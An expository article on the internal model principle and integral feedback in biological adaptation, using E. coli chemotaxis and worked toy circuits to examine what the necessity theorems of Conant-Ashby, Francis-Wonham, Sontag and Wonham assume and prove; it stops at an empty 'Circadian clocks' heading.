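# What biological integral control shows about inferring internal models from function

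## Perfect adaptation, integral feedback and the idea of an internal model

Integral control holds a quantity at a set level. One component adds up past deviations from that level, and the system corrects the quantity in proportion to the sum. Most industrial controllers work this way, and since about 2000 biologists have argued that living cells do too. Their best-studied example is how the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* looks for food.

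The cell swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. Each run lasts about a second. Then a few of the flagellar motors reverse and the cell tumbles, flailing for a tenth of a second before it runs again in a random new direction. As Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains, the cell is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at two points along its body, so it compares concentrations over time. When the concentration of an attractant (a chemical it swims towards) rises during a run, the cell tumbles less often and so tends to keep going the same way.

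An experimenter can also raise the attractant concentration everywhere at once and leave it there. *Chemotactic Responses of Tethered Bacteria* (Block, 1983) reports that the cells then run without tumbling for minutes. A sudden fall in concentration causes a much shorter spell of tumbling. In both cases, the tumbling rate then drifts back to its original level, although the attractant stays at its new concentration. This return lets the cell follow gradients over backgrounds that span five orders of magnitude, because a high background concentration would otherwise overwhelm its sensing and prevent it from detecting small differences.

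A *step disturbance* is a change in the environment that happens once and then stays at a constant level. The system's *output* is the quantity being regulated, here the tumbling rate or the protein activity that controls it. *Perfect adaptation* means that the output returns exactly to its earlier value while the disturbance persists. An exact return is an idealisation. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) describes the signal in bacterial chemotaxis (movement steered by chemicals) as adapting near-perfectly.

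Early models of chemotaxis relied on finely tuned biochemical parameters to make the steady tumbling rate the same at every concentration. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed instead a network in which adaptation follows from how the components connect. They simulated it many times with all its parameters randomly raised or lowered by a factor of two, and over 80 per cent of the altered networks still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. In the ideal case, called *robust perfect adaptation*, adaptation stays perfect when the system's own parameters change, without fine tuning. However, the simulated networks' recovery times varied a good deal, and the activity level to which such a network returns also depends on its enzyme concentrations. It therefore makes little sense to call a network robust without saying which property is meant.

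### A circuit with two variables

A very small circuit shows how adaptation of this kind can work. Let y be the output, measured as a deviation from its set point, so that y = 0 means "at the set point" and y is also the error. Let u be the disturbance and z a second internal variable. The circuit obeys

dy/dt = u - z - 2y

dz/dt = y

The disturbance pushes the output up, z pushes it down, and the term -2y pulls it back towards zero. The second equation makes z an *integrator*, a component whose rate of change is proportional to the error, so its state is the accumulated error. Because z acts back on y, the two equations form a loop of *integral feedback*, and z stops changing only when the error is zero.

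Suppose that y and z both start at 0 and that u jumps from 0 to 1 at time 0 and stays there. Differentiate the first equation and put y in place of dz/dt, and the result for all later times is

d²y/dt² + 2 dy/dt + y = 0, with y = 0 and dy/dt = 1 at the start.

The solution is y(t) = t e^(-t). Integrating this error from time 0 to t gives the integrator's state, z(t) = 1 - (1 + t) e^(-t).

| Time | Output y | Integrator z |
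|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |

The output rises to a peak of about 0.37 at t = 1 and returns to 0, while z settles at 1, the size of the disturbance. A second jump, from 1 to 3, would produce the same pulse at twice the height and leave z at 3. Once the output has returned to 0, only z still reflects the level of the disturbance.

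We can see that the output must return to zero without solving the equations. If the output y settled at 0.1, the integrator z would keep growing by 0.1 per unit of time and push the output down harder and harder, so y could not stay at 0.1. The same reasoning rules out any other nonzero value, because z is constant only when y = 0. *Remarks on Feedforward Circuits, Adaptation, and Pulse Memory* (2008) makes the same argument for a near-identical circuit. At a steady state dz/dt is zero, and since dz/dt is a multiple of y, y must also be zero.

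That argument doesn't depend on the number 2 or on how strongly u or z acts on the output. Moderate changes to any of them leave the resting value of y at exactly 0. Without its integrator, the circuit is dy/dt = u - 2y, which comes to rest at 0.5 after a unit step. Strengthening the pull from 2 to 20 reduces the leftover error to 0.05, but no finite strength removes it. Engineers knew this by the 1930s. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, recalls that in the classical theory, feedback of the error alone could shrink the final error only with very high gain (a very strong reaction to error), whereas an added integrator brought it to zero with moderate gain.

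One could also cancel the disturbance at its source by measuring u and subtracting a fraction g of it, so that dy/dt = u - gu - 2y. This gives perfect adaptation only through fine tuning. If g is exactly 1, the output never moves, but if g is 0.9, the output settles at 0.05 after a unit step.

The argument about resting points shows where the circuit can come to rest, but not whether it will. Without the term -2y, the response to a unit step is y = sin t, an oscillation that never dies away, even though the integrator is still in place. An engineer must therefore both supply the integrator and make the whole loop stable.

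### Why the integrator came to be called a model

Perfect adaptation is always to some class of disturbances. The toy circuit adapts to steps. If u instead climbs steadily at rate c, the output settles at c rather than returning to zero, and z stays a fixed distance behind u. Something similar happens in the bacterium. In one experiment, Block fixed cells to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor turned the cell body instead of the filament, and supplied attractant so that the occupancy of the cells' receptors changed linearly with time. The fraction of time the motors spent in the running direction shifted by a fixed amount that depended on how steeply the occupancy changed.

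Control theorists describe a class of disturbances with an *exosystem*, an imagined system that generates them. For constant disturbances, the exosystem has a single variable w with the law dw/dt = 0, and the disturbance is u = w, so each starting value of w gives a different constant. The law does not produce the jump in a step disturbance, so theorists treat the jump as a restart with a new value of w. For sinusoidal disturbances of a known frequency, the exosystem is an oscillator of that frequency. The exosystem is a compact way to specify which disturbances the regulator has to cope with, and nobody supposes that the bacterium's surroundings contain such a device. As Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Wonham himself called the environment in this role a "convenient fiction".

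When y = 0 in the toy circuit, the integrator's law becomes dz/dt = 0, which is also the exosystem's law, so z, like w, can hold any constant value. Once the circuit has adapted, z equals the disturbance. It reaches that value without access to u, since only the error enters its equation. The integrator is therefore an *internal model* in the control-theory sense: a subsystem, driven only by the error, that can itself generate every disturbance in the class that the system rejects. The *internal model principle* is the family of theorems under which a successful regulator must contain one. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, adds an intuitive reading, in which the subsystem produces its "best guess" of the external input from how far the output is from zero. In the toy circuit the guess is z, which is off by 1 at the moment of the step and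 by 0.04 at t = 5.

The word "model" sounds more natural for other disturbances. If a sine wave that advances by one radian per unit of time drives the toy circuit, the output oscillates indefinitely at half the wave's amplitude. To remove the oscillation entirely and robustly, the circuit would need its own oscillator at the same frequency, which looks much more like a copy of something outside, and the copy would have to be accurate. In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) regard this need for calibration as the main obstacle to applying the theory in realistic environments. They count integral control as the theory's clearest success because the law dz/dt = 0 contains nothing to calibrate, which means that the internal model that works best in practice, the integrator, also contains the least.

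### From cybernetics to cell biology

The idea that successful behaviour requires a model predates the theorems. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the nervous system works by running a process parallel to external events. Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They measured a regulator's success by how little the outcomes vary, and showed that the simplest of the most successful regulators chooses its actions as a function of the state of the system it regulates. This, they wrote, changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". Francis and Wonham named the principle in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975), where they proved a version for linear systems whose regulation survives small changes in their parameters, and followed it with *The internal model principle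 of control theory* (1976). The principle reached biology around 2000, when *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) showed that Barkai and Leibler's network already contains integral control, and argued that robust perfect adaptation requires it in some form. Sontag cites work of this kind as a motive for his theorem, which drops the engineers' division between a controller and what it controls, since that division is hard to draw inside a cell.

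Conant and Ashby's result and Francis and Wonham's share a slogan, but they concern different achievements and attach different meanings to "model", so this history is not a series of improvements to one theorem. Conant and Ashby called regulation by error primitive and inferior, since some variation in the outcome always remains. In their example, a cow's blood has to cool before an error-driven centre in the brain can respond, whereas sensors in the skin can give warning of the cold beforehand. The toy circuit does badly by that standard, because its output strays to 0.37 before it recovers. Francis and Wonham asked only where the error ends up, and whether it still ends at zero when the parameters shift a little. The toy circuit succeeds by their standard, and the scheme that measures u and subtracts it fails.

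Engineers mostly use the internal model principle to design controllers, while biologists and neuroscientists use it to analyze systems that already exist (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*). A scientist observes that a cell adapts to every disturbance in some class and asks what the cell must contain to do so. For *E. coli*, the predicted component is an integrator, and the usual candidate is the pattern of methyl groups that enzymes add to and remove from the cell's receptors.

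One question about such an inference is whether the inferred variable is a model in any sense that matters outside control theory. The variable z follows the same law as the disturbance and comes to match its value, but that law is only that nothing changes. Baltieri and colleagues observe that researchers in cognitive science, artificial intelligence and control theory all refer to internal models, and that it is unclear whether they mean the same formal object.

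Another question is how much structure the function forces on the system. The theorems do not guarantee that any single molecule acts as the integrator. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) states that one should be able to "recast" any system that adapts to steps as one that integrates its error, but this may require new variables that mix many of the old ones. Two cells with quite different chemistry might therefore satisfy the same theorem.

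The last question is whether one can reason from function to structure in general. A *necessity theorem* has the form "any system that performs this function, under these assumptions, has this structure". People who study artificial intelligence want such theorems for trained systems, whose abilities are far easier to observe than their workings. *The Internal Model Principle*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses whether the principle could count as a *selection theorem*, a result that says what internal structure is favoured when systems are selected for certain behaviour. Bacterial adaptation is a good test case because its function can be stated in a line and biologists know the proteins well enough to check the inferred structure.

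## What the necessity theorems assume and prove

Sontag describes the internal model principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions. What each theorem proves depends on how it defines a class of disturbances and what counts as reproducing one. A system whose output is always 0 regulates perfectly against every disturbance, yet no part of it can generate any of them. A theorem that regulation requires an internal model must therefore either exclude this system with an extra premise or define "model" so loosely that even this system has one.

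### Conant and Ashby: the simplest of the best regulators

Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns the events that can occur in the system to be regulated, the actions open to the regulator, and the outcomes. An event and an action together fix the outcome. The events have fixed probabilities, and a regulator is a table that gives the probability of each action for each event. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter, and it is 0 when the same outcome always occurs. The theorem uses a loose definition of a model, in which the regulator is a model of the system if its action is a function of the event, action = h(event).

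The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal regulator, faced with the same event, sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Shifting a little probability between the two actions, in the right direction, would make A and B more unequal in frequency, which always lowers the entropy. But an optimal regulator's entropy is already as low as possible, so all the actions it ever takes for a given event must lead to the same outcome. Picking one of those actions for each event and discarding the others gives an equally good regulator whose action is a function of the event.

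The theorem's title overstates this result. For example, a room might have two heaters and a cooler, where either heater brings the temperature to 20 degrees on a cold day and the cooler does so on a hot one. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between the heaters on cold days holds the temperature perfectly, but its action is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby conceded that such regulators exist and called them unnecessarily complex. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the theorem shows only that some good regulators are models, not that every one is. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) notes that critics have also found the theorem's definitions of "model" and "goodness" too loose.

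Both definitions allow odd cases. If one heat pump brought the room to 20 degrees in any weather, a regulator that always left it on would be optimal, and h would assign the same action to every event. Any fixed action is likewise optimal in the system whose output is always 0. A regulator that let the room freeze to exactly the same temperature every day would also count as optimal, because entropy does not measure whether an outcome is good.

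The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to the event itself. If the regulator has only an unreliable thermometer, the same argument makes its action a function of the reading, which may differ on two equally cold days. Even when every premise holds, h only relates actions to events. We can't deduce from it what variables are inside the regulator or what laws they obey, so we can't deduce that the regulator contains an integrator.

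### Francis and Wonham: regulation that survives changes in the plant

Francis and Wonham's theorem does lead to an integrator, but it needs more premises. It assumes that the thing to be regulated, the *plant*, is separate from the controller, which receives measurements and sends back a control signal. The plant, the controller and the exosystem are all linear, meaning that each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of variables with constant weights. The controller must keep the whole loop stable and drive the error to zero for every signal the exosystem can generate, even when the plant's parameters change a little. Francis and Wonham proved that such a controller must use feedback of the regulated variable and contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals", as Bin and colleagues quote from the 1975 paper.

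The core of the argument is simplest for one output and a controller that receives only the error. Once regulation has succeeded, the error is zero but the disturbance remains, so the controller must keep producing, without any input, the signal that cancels it. If the disturbance is constant, the controller needs an integrator, a variable that can hold any constant value when its input is zero. A leaky variable, with the law dz/dt = y - cz and c above zero, would decay, and the disturbance would affect the output again. By the same reasoning, a sinusoidal disturbance requires an oscillator of the same frequency.

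This argument assumed that the controller works from the error. In the full theorem, that follows from the robustness premise. The scheme that measures the disturbance u and subtracts all of it regulates perfectly without an integrator. But if the plant becomes slightly more sensitive to the disturbance, the subtraction no longer cancels it, and nothing corrects the resulting error because the controller receives no information about the output. Without the robustness premise, this scheme would be a counterexample to the theorem.

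Robustness also explains the word "reduplicated". Suppose a single disturbance w pushes on two outputs in the ratio 1 to 2. One integrator, driven by the error in one output and acting on both in the same ratio, brings both back to zero. If a change in the plant alters the ratio to 1 to 3, that integrator still restores the output that drives it but leaves the other off target. Two integrators, each driven by the error in its own output, bring both back to zero whatever the ratio. In general, the controller needs one copy of the exosystem's dynamics for each regulated output. *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (2015) states that a controller that stabilises the loop regulates robustly if and only if it contains this many copies. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) adds that an engineer can therefore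 design the controller in two steps, first building in the model and then stabilising the loop.

The controller needs to model only the exosystem signals that persist. A disturbance that dies away needs no model, so *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) restates the principle as a requirement to build in all the "unstable" dynamics of the signal generator, where "unstable" covers any signal that persists, including a constant. The same work proves that the model is necessary from reference signals alone, which are the targets the output has to follow. A controller with a moving target therefore needs an internal model even if nothing disturbs the plant.

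The division into plant and controller matters because the perturbations apply only to the plant. If the toy circuit's integrator leaks slightly, so that dz/dt = y - 0.01z, the output settles at about 0.01 after a unit step instead of returning to zero. If a theorem required exact regulation under changes to the controller too, it would exclude the integrators it was meant to identify. A cell has no clear division between plant and controller, and Sontag adds that, for *E. coli*, robustness in Francis and Wonham's sense would mean perfect adaptation even with arbitrary direct connections between the chemicals outside and the signal to the motors. It is hard to see how an experimenter could check that.

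Few biological systems are even approximately linear, and Ruffini points out that no complete nonlinear counterpart of the linear results, with the same guarantees, is generally available. One reason is that a nonlinear plant changes what the controller has to generate. Suppose the plant responds to the square of a disturbance that oscillates at frequency 1. The square of a sine wave is a constant plus an oscillation at frequency 2, so the controller must generate those two signals and doesn't need an oscillator of frequency 1. It then models the correction the plant needs, which is no longer a copy of the disturbance. The robustness premise is also a problem. Bin and colleagues cite a proof that no controller with finitely many variables can keep the final error at exactly zero under arbitrary perturbations of a nonlinear plant, so a theorem that assumed such a controller would not apply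 to any real case.

### Sontag: from a zero to an integrator

Sontag's theorem replaces the division into plant and controller and the requirement of robustness with *signal detection*, the condition that sudden changes in the input show up in the output. This is an unusual requirement for a regulator. The designer of a car's suspension would like passengers not to notice a bump at all, but a bacterium has to detect a change in its surroundings before it returns to normal.

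For linear systems the proof takes a few lines of algebra. It uses the Laplace transform, a standard device that replaces functions of time with functions of a new variable s. For a system that starts at rest, the transform turns differentiation into multiplication by s and integration into division by s. The toy circuit's equations, dy/dt = u - z - 2y and dz/dt = y, become

sy = u - z - 2y

sz = y

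Eliminating z gives

y = [s / (s² + 2s + 1)] u

The fraction in brackets is the system's *transfer function*. For any linear system of the kind Sontag considers, the transfer function is a ratio p(s)/q(s) of two polynomials with no common factor, where p has a lower degree than q. Here p = s and q = s² + 2s + 1.

The transfer function's value at s = 0 is the ratio of the final output to a constant input. The circuit without its integrator has the transfer function 1/(s + 2), which is 0.5 at s = 0, and its output settles at 0.5 after a unit step. If a system rejects constants, its transfer function must be 0 at s = 0, so p(0) = 0. The transfer function then has a *zero* at s = 0, and s is a factor of p.

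The next move is to divide q by p, as one divides whole numbers with a remainder:

q = ap + b, where b has a lower degree than p

For the toy circuit this is s² + 2s + 1 = (s + 2)s + 1, so that a = s + 2 and b = 1. The relation between input and output is qy = pu. Put ap + b in place of q, divide by p and rearrange, and the result is

y = (1/a) [u - (b/p) y]

This equation describes a feedback loop. The system passes the output through a component b/p, subtracts the result from the input and passes the difference through a component 1/a. Since s is a factor of p, the feedback component contains the factor 1/s, and dividing by s is integrating. The remainder b cannot cancel this factor: at s = 0 the division gives q(0) = b(0), and q(0) is not zero because p and q have no common factor. The zero in the transfer function has become an integrator in the feedback path. For the toy circuit, the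 loop is

y = [1/(s + 2)] [u - (1/s) y]

and (1/s) y is z, the integrator with which the circuit began.

Other disturbances work in the same way. Each class of disturbance has a polynomial π(s) that encodes the exosystem's law: s for constants, s² + ω² for sine waves of frequency ω, and s² for ramps. The output goes to zero for every signal in the class only if π is a factor of p. The feedback component b/p then contains a part with denominator π, and one can write that part's equations so that, with no input, they are the exosystem's equations.

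The proof uses the signal detection assumption when it divides by p. A system whose output is always 0 has p = 0, so the division is impossible and the proof yields no integrator. A scheme that measures u and subtracts all of it also has p = 0, because the disturbance never affects its output. Sontag's premises exclude this scheme because it cancels the disturbance completely, while Francis and Wonham's exclude it because it fails when the plant changes.

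Transfer functions are not available for nonlinear systems, so Sontag's general theorem takes another route. It concerns systems with one input and one output, in which the input enters the equations multiplied by a function of the state. Such a system adapts to a class of inputs if, for every input in the class and every starting state, its variables stay bounded and its output goes to 0. The theorem asserts that there is then a *change of coordinates*, a redescription of the system by new variables computed from the old ones, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. In the new description, the variables fall into two groups:

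dz₁/dt = f₁(z₁, z₂) + u g₁(z₁, z₂)

dz₂/dt = f₂(y, z₂)

The output y depends only on z₁. The group z₂ is the internal model, and it receives only y. When y stays at 0, z₂ can generate every input in the class through a fixed readout function.

Precisely, signal detection means that if one differentiates the output repeatedly, the current input must appear at some fixed stage, with a coefficient that is nonzero in every state. In the toy circuit, u appears in the first derivative, dy/dt = u - z - 2y, with coefficient 1. The proof first shows that, for every input in the class, the system has a trajectory on which the output is always 0. All derivatives of the output are also 0 on that trajectory, so one can set the derivative containing u to 0 and solve for u, and the solution depends only on z₂. In the toy circuit, 0 = u - z gives u = z. If the coefficient of u could be zero, one could not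 solve for u, and nothing would tie the internal variables to the disturbance.

Sontag finds the trajectory with zero output by following the system for a long time and looking at the states it keeps returning to. The proof therefore needs the system's variables to stay bounded and the exosystem to keep coming back close to wherever it started. Constants and sine waves meet the condition on the exosystem. The nonlinear theorem leaves out ramps because they don't meet it, although the linear proof covers them.

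Two further technical conditions on the system's equations guarantee that the change of coordinates works everywhere and that y alone drives the internal model. Linear systems satisfy them automatically, but Sontag admits that they are quite strong for nonlinear ones. If they fail, the decomposition may hold only near a particular state, or the internal model may also receive the derivatives of y.

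### The chemotaxis example

Sontag illustrates the theorem with a published model of the chemotaxis pathway in *E. coli*. The cell has receptors that are either free, with concentration x₁, or bound to the attractant, with concentration x₂. The input u is the concentration of attractant outside the cell, and a₁ to a₆ are positive constants:

dx₁/dt = a₁ - a₂x₁ + a₃x₂ - a₄x₁u

dx₂/dt = a₅ - a₆x₂ + a₄x₁u

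The output y is the steady level of receptor activity minus its current level. Up to a constant factor, this is

y = (a₁ + a₅) - [a₂x₁ + (a₆ - a₃)x₂]

Let B = x₁ + x₂ be the total receptor concentration. Adding the two equations cancels the binding terms and leaves dB/dt = y, so B integrates the output.

B can stand for the input without being equal to it. For example, if a₂ and a₆ are 2 and the other constants are 1 (values chosen for easy arithmetic, with no biological meaning), then B = 2 - 3/(4 + u) once the system has adapted. B is then 1.25 with no attractant, 1.4 when u = 1 and 1.5 when u = 2. The formula u = 3/(2 - B) - 4 recovers the input from B, and it is the readout function in the theorem.

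The example also shows why an equation of the right form is not enough to make a variable an internal model. Signal detection fails in this model if a₆ equals a₂ + a₃, because free and bound receptors are then equally active and the output does not depend on the attractant. The equation dB/dt = y still holds, but y is now a function of B alone and equals 0 at only one value of B. Since B can rest only at that value, it cannot generate all constants, so it integrates the error without being an internal model in the control-theory sense.

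Sontag remarks that "there is no point in applying the theorem" here, because anyone who has the equations can find the integrator directly. The theorem would be more useful to a biologist who has seen a cell adapt but does not yet know its equations. That biologist can check some of the premises by experiment, such as whether the output reacts to a sudden change and then returns, but cannot check the technical conditions, which concern functions computed from the equations. For a nonlinear cell with unknown equations, the theorem therefore gives a good reason to look for an integrator but does not prove that one exists.

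### The abstract version and its premises

Wonham also sought a version that did not depend on differential equations. He proved one for abstract automata in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976), and later developed versions for smooth nonlinear systems with Hepburn. In his 2018 note, Wonham reduces the setting to sets and functions. The total state consists of the states of the environment, the controller and the plant, and a fixed rule updates it at each time step. The environment, called the exosystem, evolves regardless of what the controller and plant do. A cell that used up the nutrient it was sensing would break this condition.

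The other premises of the theorem are these:

- **Stability and perfect regulation.** From any starting point, the whole system reaches a set of states in which the error is zero, and it stays there. Within this set, each environment state goes with exactly one total state.
- **Error feedback.** While the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- **Detectability.** Different environment states eventually produce different sequences of controller states.

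Suppose the environment cycles through three states and the controller has to match it. Whenever they differ, the error corrects the controller. Once they match, the controller receives no correction, so it must step through the three states by itself. Wonham's theorem generalises this example by showing that, while the error is zero, the controller updates its state by its own rule, its state changes in step with the environment's, and different environment states correspond to different controller states.

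The rule follows from error feedback, and it applies throughout the final set because every state in that set has zero error. If two environment states shared a controller state, the controller would pass through the same sequence of states from then on in both cases, which detectability rules out. Without detectability, a controller with a single unchanging state could satisfy the other premises, and they would again allow the system whose output is always 0.

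The error-feedback premise already contains much of the conclusion, so Wonham tries to derive that premise from robustness. He assumes that, as the parameters of the environment and the plant vary, the states of both range over every possible value while the controller's present and next states stay the same. The controller's next state can then depend only on its present state. Wonham calls the assumption crucial, and it is much stronger than requiring regulation to survive small changes.

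Baltieri and colleagues rebuilt Hepburn and Wonham's result from explicit assumptions and questioned two of them. They consider error feedback a strong assumption because many control strategies violate it. For example, a thermostat that has to keep a draughty room within half a degree of its target must respond to each draught before the temperature leaves that range. A controller that must keep reacting to noise is never autonomous, so the theorem does not apply to it, however well it regulates.

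Taken literally, the premises exclude even the toy circuit, because its output approaches 0 after a step but does not reach it in finite time. Widening the target to a narrow band around 0 does not help, because the output inside the band still differs slightly from 0 and so still drives the integrator.

Baltieri and colleagues mainly object to the assumption that each environment state corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. They call it "hard to motivate in practice", although it is arguably the core of the result. A small change to the toy circuit breaks this assumption. Suppose two integrators, z and v, replace the original one, with dz/dt = y and dv/dt = y, and their sum pushes the output down. The circuit still adapts perfectly to steps, but the difference between z and v never changes, so their final values depend on where they started. After a unit step, z and v end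 at 0.5 and 0.5 if they started at 0 and 0, but stay at 1 and 0 if they started there. The same disturbance now corresponds to many resting states, so the controller's full state is no longer a function of the environment's. The sum of z and v still equals the disturbance, so the circuit has an internal model in Sontag's sense even though it violates the abstract theorem's premise.

Without that assumption, Baltieri and colleagues still prove that the controller models the combined system of environment, plant and controller. They define a model as a simpler system whose states correspond to groups of states of the larger system and whose dynamics agree with the larger system's. They consider this the stronger theorem because it needs fewer premises, but its conclusion is also weaker. The controller's state is already part of the combined state, so the only further claim is that it evolves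 by its own rule when the error is zero, which already follows from error feedback.

Virgo and colleagues also drop the assumption of error feedback. They prove that whenever an agent keeps itself and its environment within some set of good states, an observer can consistently interpret the agent as holding beliefs about the environment and updating them. The result assumes almost nothing beyond successful regulation, but the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial.

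## What an integrator's state says about the environment

Once the toy circuit has adapted to a step, its integrator follows the same law as the disturbance, dz/dt = 0, and has the same value. The wiring fixes the law before any disturbance occurs, but the integrator reaches the value by accumulating the error. After a unit step, z reaches 1 only because the error over the whole pulse adds up to 1.

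The value of z preserves very little of the history of u. z ends at 3 whether u jumps from 0 to 3 at once or jumps first to 1 and later to 3. After that, nothing in the circuit records when u jumped or how many times.

### Ramps and sine waves

We can read the integrator's law as a forecast that the disturbance will stay constant. While the error is zero, z does not change, so it will keep cancelling the disturbance only if the disturbance also stays constant.

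Suppose instead that the disturbance climbs steadily, so that u = rt. The circuit's equations, dy/dt = u - z - 2y and dz/dt = y, then combine into

d²y/dt² + 2 dy/dt + y = r

After the initial transient, y stays constant at r, because z has to rise at rate r to keep pace with u, and it rises only while there is an error. Block's tethered bacteria showed an offset of this kind. With y = r and dy/dt = 0, the first equation gives z = rt - 2r = r(t - 2), so z always equals the value u had two time units earlier. An integrator ten times as fast, with dz/dt = 10y, would cut the error to r/10 without removing it.

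For a sine wave of frequency ω, we can use the circuit's transfer function, s/(s + 1)². Putting s = iω, where i is the square root of -1, and taking the magnitude gives the size of the output's oscillation relative to the disturbance's:

ω/(1 + ω²)

The same method gives 1/(1 + ω²) for z, and 1/√(4 + ω²) for the output of the circuit without its integrator.

| Frequency ω | Output y | Integrator z | Output without the integrator |
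|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

At ω = 0.1 a full cycle takes about 63 time units, so the disturbance hardly changes during the two units by which z lags. The forecast is nearly right, and the integrator cuts the error from 0.50 to 0.10. At ω = 1, z swings half as far as u and trails it by a quarter of a cycle, and the output would be slightly steadier without the integrator. At ω = 10, z barely moves, but the error is small again because the output responds too slowly to follow the disturbance. A small error is therefore poor evidence that anything inside a system tracks the disturbance.

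### What better forecasts require

The exosystem for ramps has two variables, a level and a slope, and the slope stays constant. A circuit that rejects ramps needs a second integrator, v, to go with it:

dy/dt = u - z - 2y

dz/dt = y + v

dv/dt = y

This circuit settles with y = 0, v = r and z = rt. The new integrator's state, v, equals the slope of the disturbance, and z now equals the disturbance with no lag. The forecast is now that the disturbance will keep changing at its present rate.

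Adding the second integrator has two drawbacks. After a step, v must return to 0, because the disturbance's slope is 0 again. Since v adds up the error, the accumulated error below the set point must equal that above it, so the output overshoots. In the original circuit, the output never drops below 0 after an upward step. The loop can also become unstable, which happens here if the strength of v's effect on z is more than doubled.

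For a sine wave of known frequency, this oscillator can replace the integrator:

dz/dt = y + q

dq/dt = -ω²z

With y = 0 these are the equations of the exosystem for that frequency. The output goes to 0 and z oscillates in step with u, but only if the oscillator's frequency matches the disturbance's. If the oscillator's frequency is 1 and the disturbance's is 1.1, the output keeps oscillating with 0.22 of the disturbance's amplitude. *Event disturbance rejection* (2025) reports the same effect in simulations of a different system, where a small synchronisation error between internal model and disturbance left a lasting error in the output. The oscillator also does not help against steps. After a unit step the output settles at 0.5, as it would with no internal model, so a circuit that has to reject both kinds of disturbance needs both components.

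Some animals can clearly predict signals that change. Bin and colleagues describe experiments in which people tracked a sinusoidally moving target by hand without delay, at up to two cycles per second. Monkeys' eyes followed regular but complicated paths with a lag of 2 to 20 milliseconds, compared with 80 to 100 milliseconds after an unpredictable jump. When cats reached for a target moving at constant speed, certain cells in the cerebellum, a brain region involved in movement, kept up their altered firing while the target was hidden for 200 to 300 milliseconds. A second integrator that stored the target's speed would behave like this, but the recordings do not establish that the cells work that way.

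### One value, several possible causes

Even for constant disturbances, it is easy to read too much into the integrator's value. Suppose some fault inside the cell adds a constant d to the push on the output:

dy/dt = u + d - z - 2y

The output still returns to 0, and z settles at u + d. If z = 3, the environment may be contributing 3 and the fault 0, or the environment 1 and the fault 2. The integrator's state reflects the total load at the point where it acts, so it can't be used on its own to tell how much of that load comes from outside the cell and how much from inside.

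Briat, Zechner and Khammash (2021), in *Design of a synthetic integral feedback circuit*, derive a more general formula. Let μ be the set point, G the plant's gain (its final output per unit of constant input), and d₁ and d₂ constant disturbances added to the plant's input and output. The integral controller's signal then settles at

μ/G - d₁ - d₂/G

They are generous in saying that the controller can "estimate" the gain and both disturbances without prior knowledge of them, because it finds only one number. With a set point of 10, a gain of 2 and no disturbances, the controller's signal is 5. It drops to 4 if d₁ rises to 1, if d₂ rises to 2, or if the gain rises to 2.5, so the signal alone is not enough to tell which of these happened. In their simulation of a controller built from DNA strands, they changed only how fast the regulated molecule breaks down. Its concentration returned to the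 set point, so the controller's state had to shift, although no outside signal had changed.

The same problem affects Sontag's chemotaxis example, in which the total receptor concentration B is the integrator. With the constants used earlier, B = 1.5 corresponds to an attractant concentration of 2. If the receptors bound attractant twice as readily, B = 1.5 would correspond to a concentration of 1. A biologist who measured B would also need to know the cell's parameters to infer the attractant concentration outside the cell.

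Engineers often accept a combined estimate of disturbances, because a controller that only has to cancel their total doesn't have to separate them. *Novel Active Disturbance Rejection Control Based on Nested Linear Extended State Observers* (2018) describes controllers that estimate a single "total disturbance", which includes outside disturbances, uncertainties and whatever the engineer's equations left out.

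A circuit can separate two causes if they follow different laws. If d is constant and u is a sine wave of known frequency, a stable circuit with both an integrator and an oscillator ends up with d in the integrator and u in the oscillator. If both are constant, no circuit that receives only y can separate them, because they affect y only through their sum.

Some disturbances also corrupt the integrator's value. If a constant e is added to the integrator's own input, so that dz/dt = y + e, the output settles at -e and z at u + 2e. For this reason, *A biology-inspired approach to the positive integral control of positive systems* (2019) limits its guarantee to disturbances that act outside the controller's own dynamics. Chemical controllers are further limited because concentrations cannot be negative. In the example with a set point of 10 and a gain of 2, they could not cancel a disturbance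 of 6 at the input, because that would require a control signal of -1.

The states of more elaborate internal models can also be hard to interpret. *A Canonical Internal Model for Disturbance Rejection* (2026) considers sinusoidal disturbances from an exosystem that the designer does not fully know, and points out that two widely used internal models cannot reconstruct the exosystem's state. It proposes another internal model whose state gives a converging estimate, but only after one subtracts a multiple of a measured plant variable.

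### Circadian clocks

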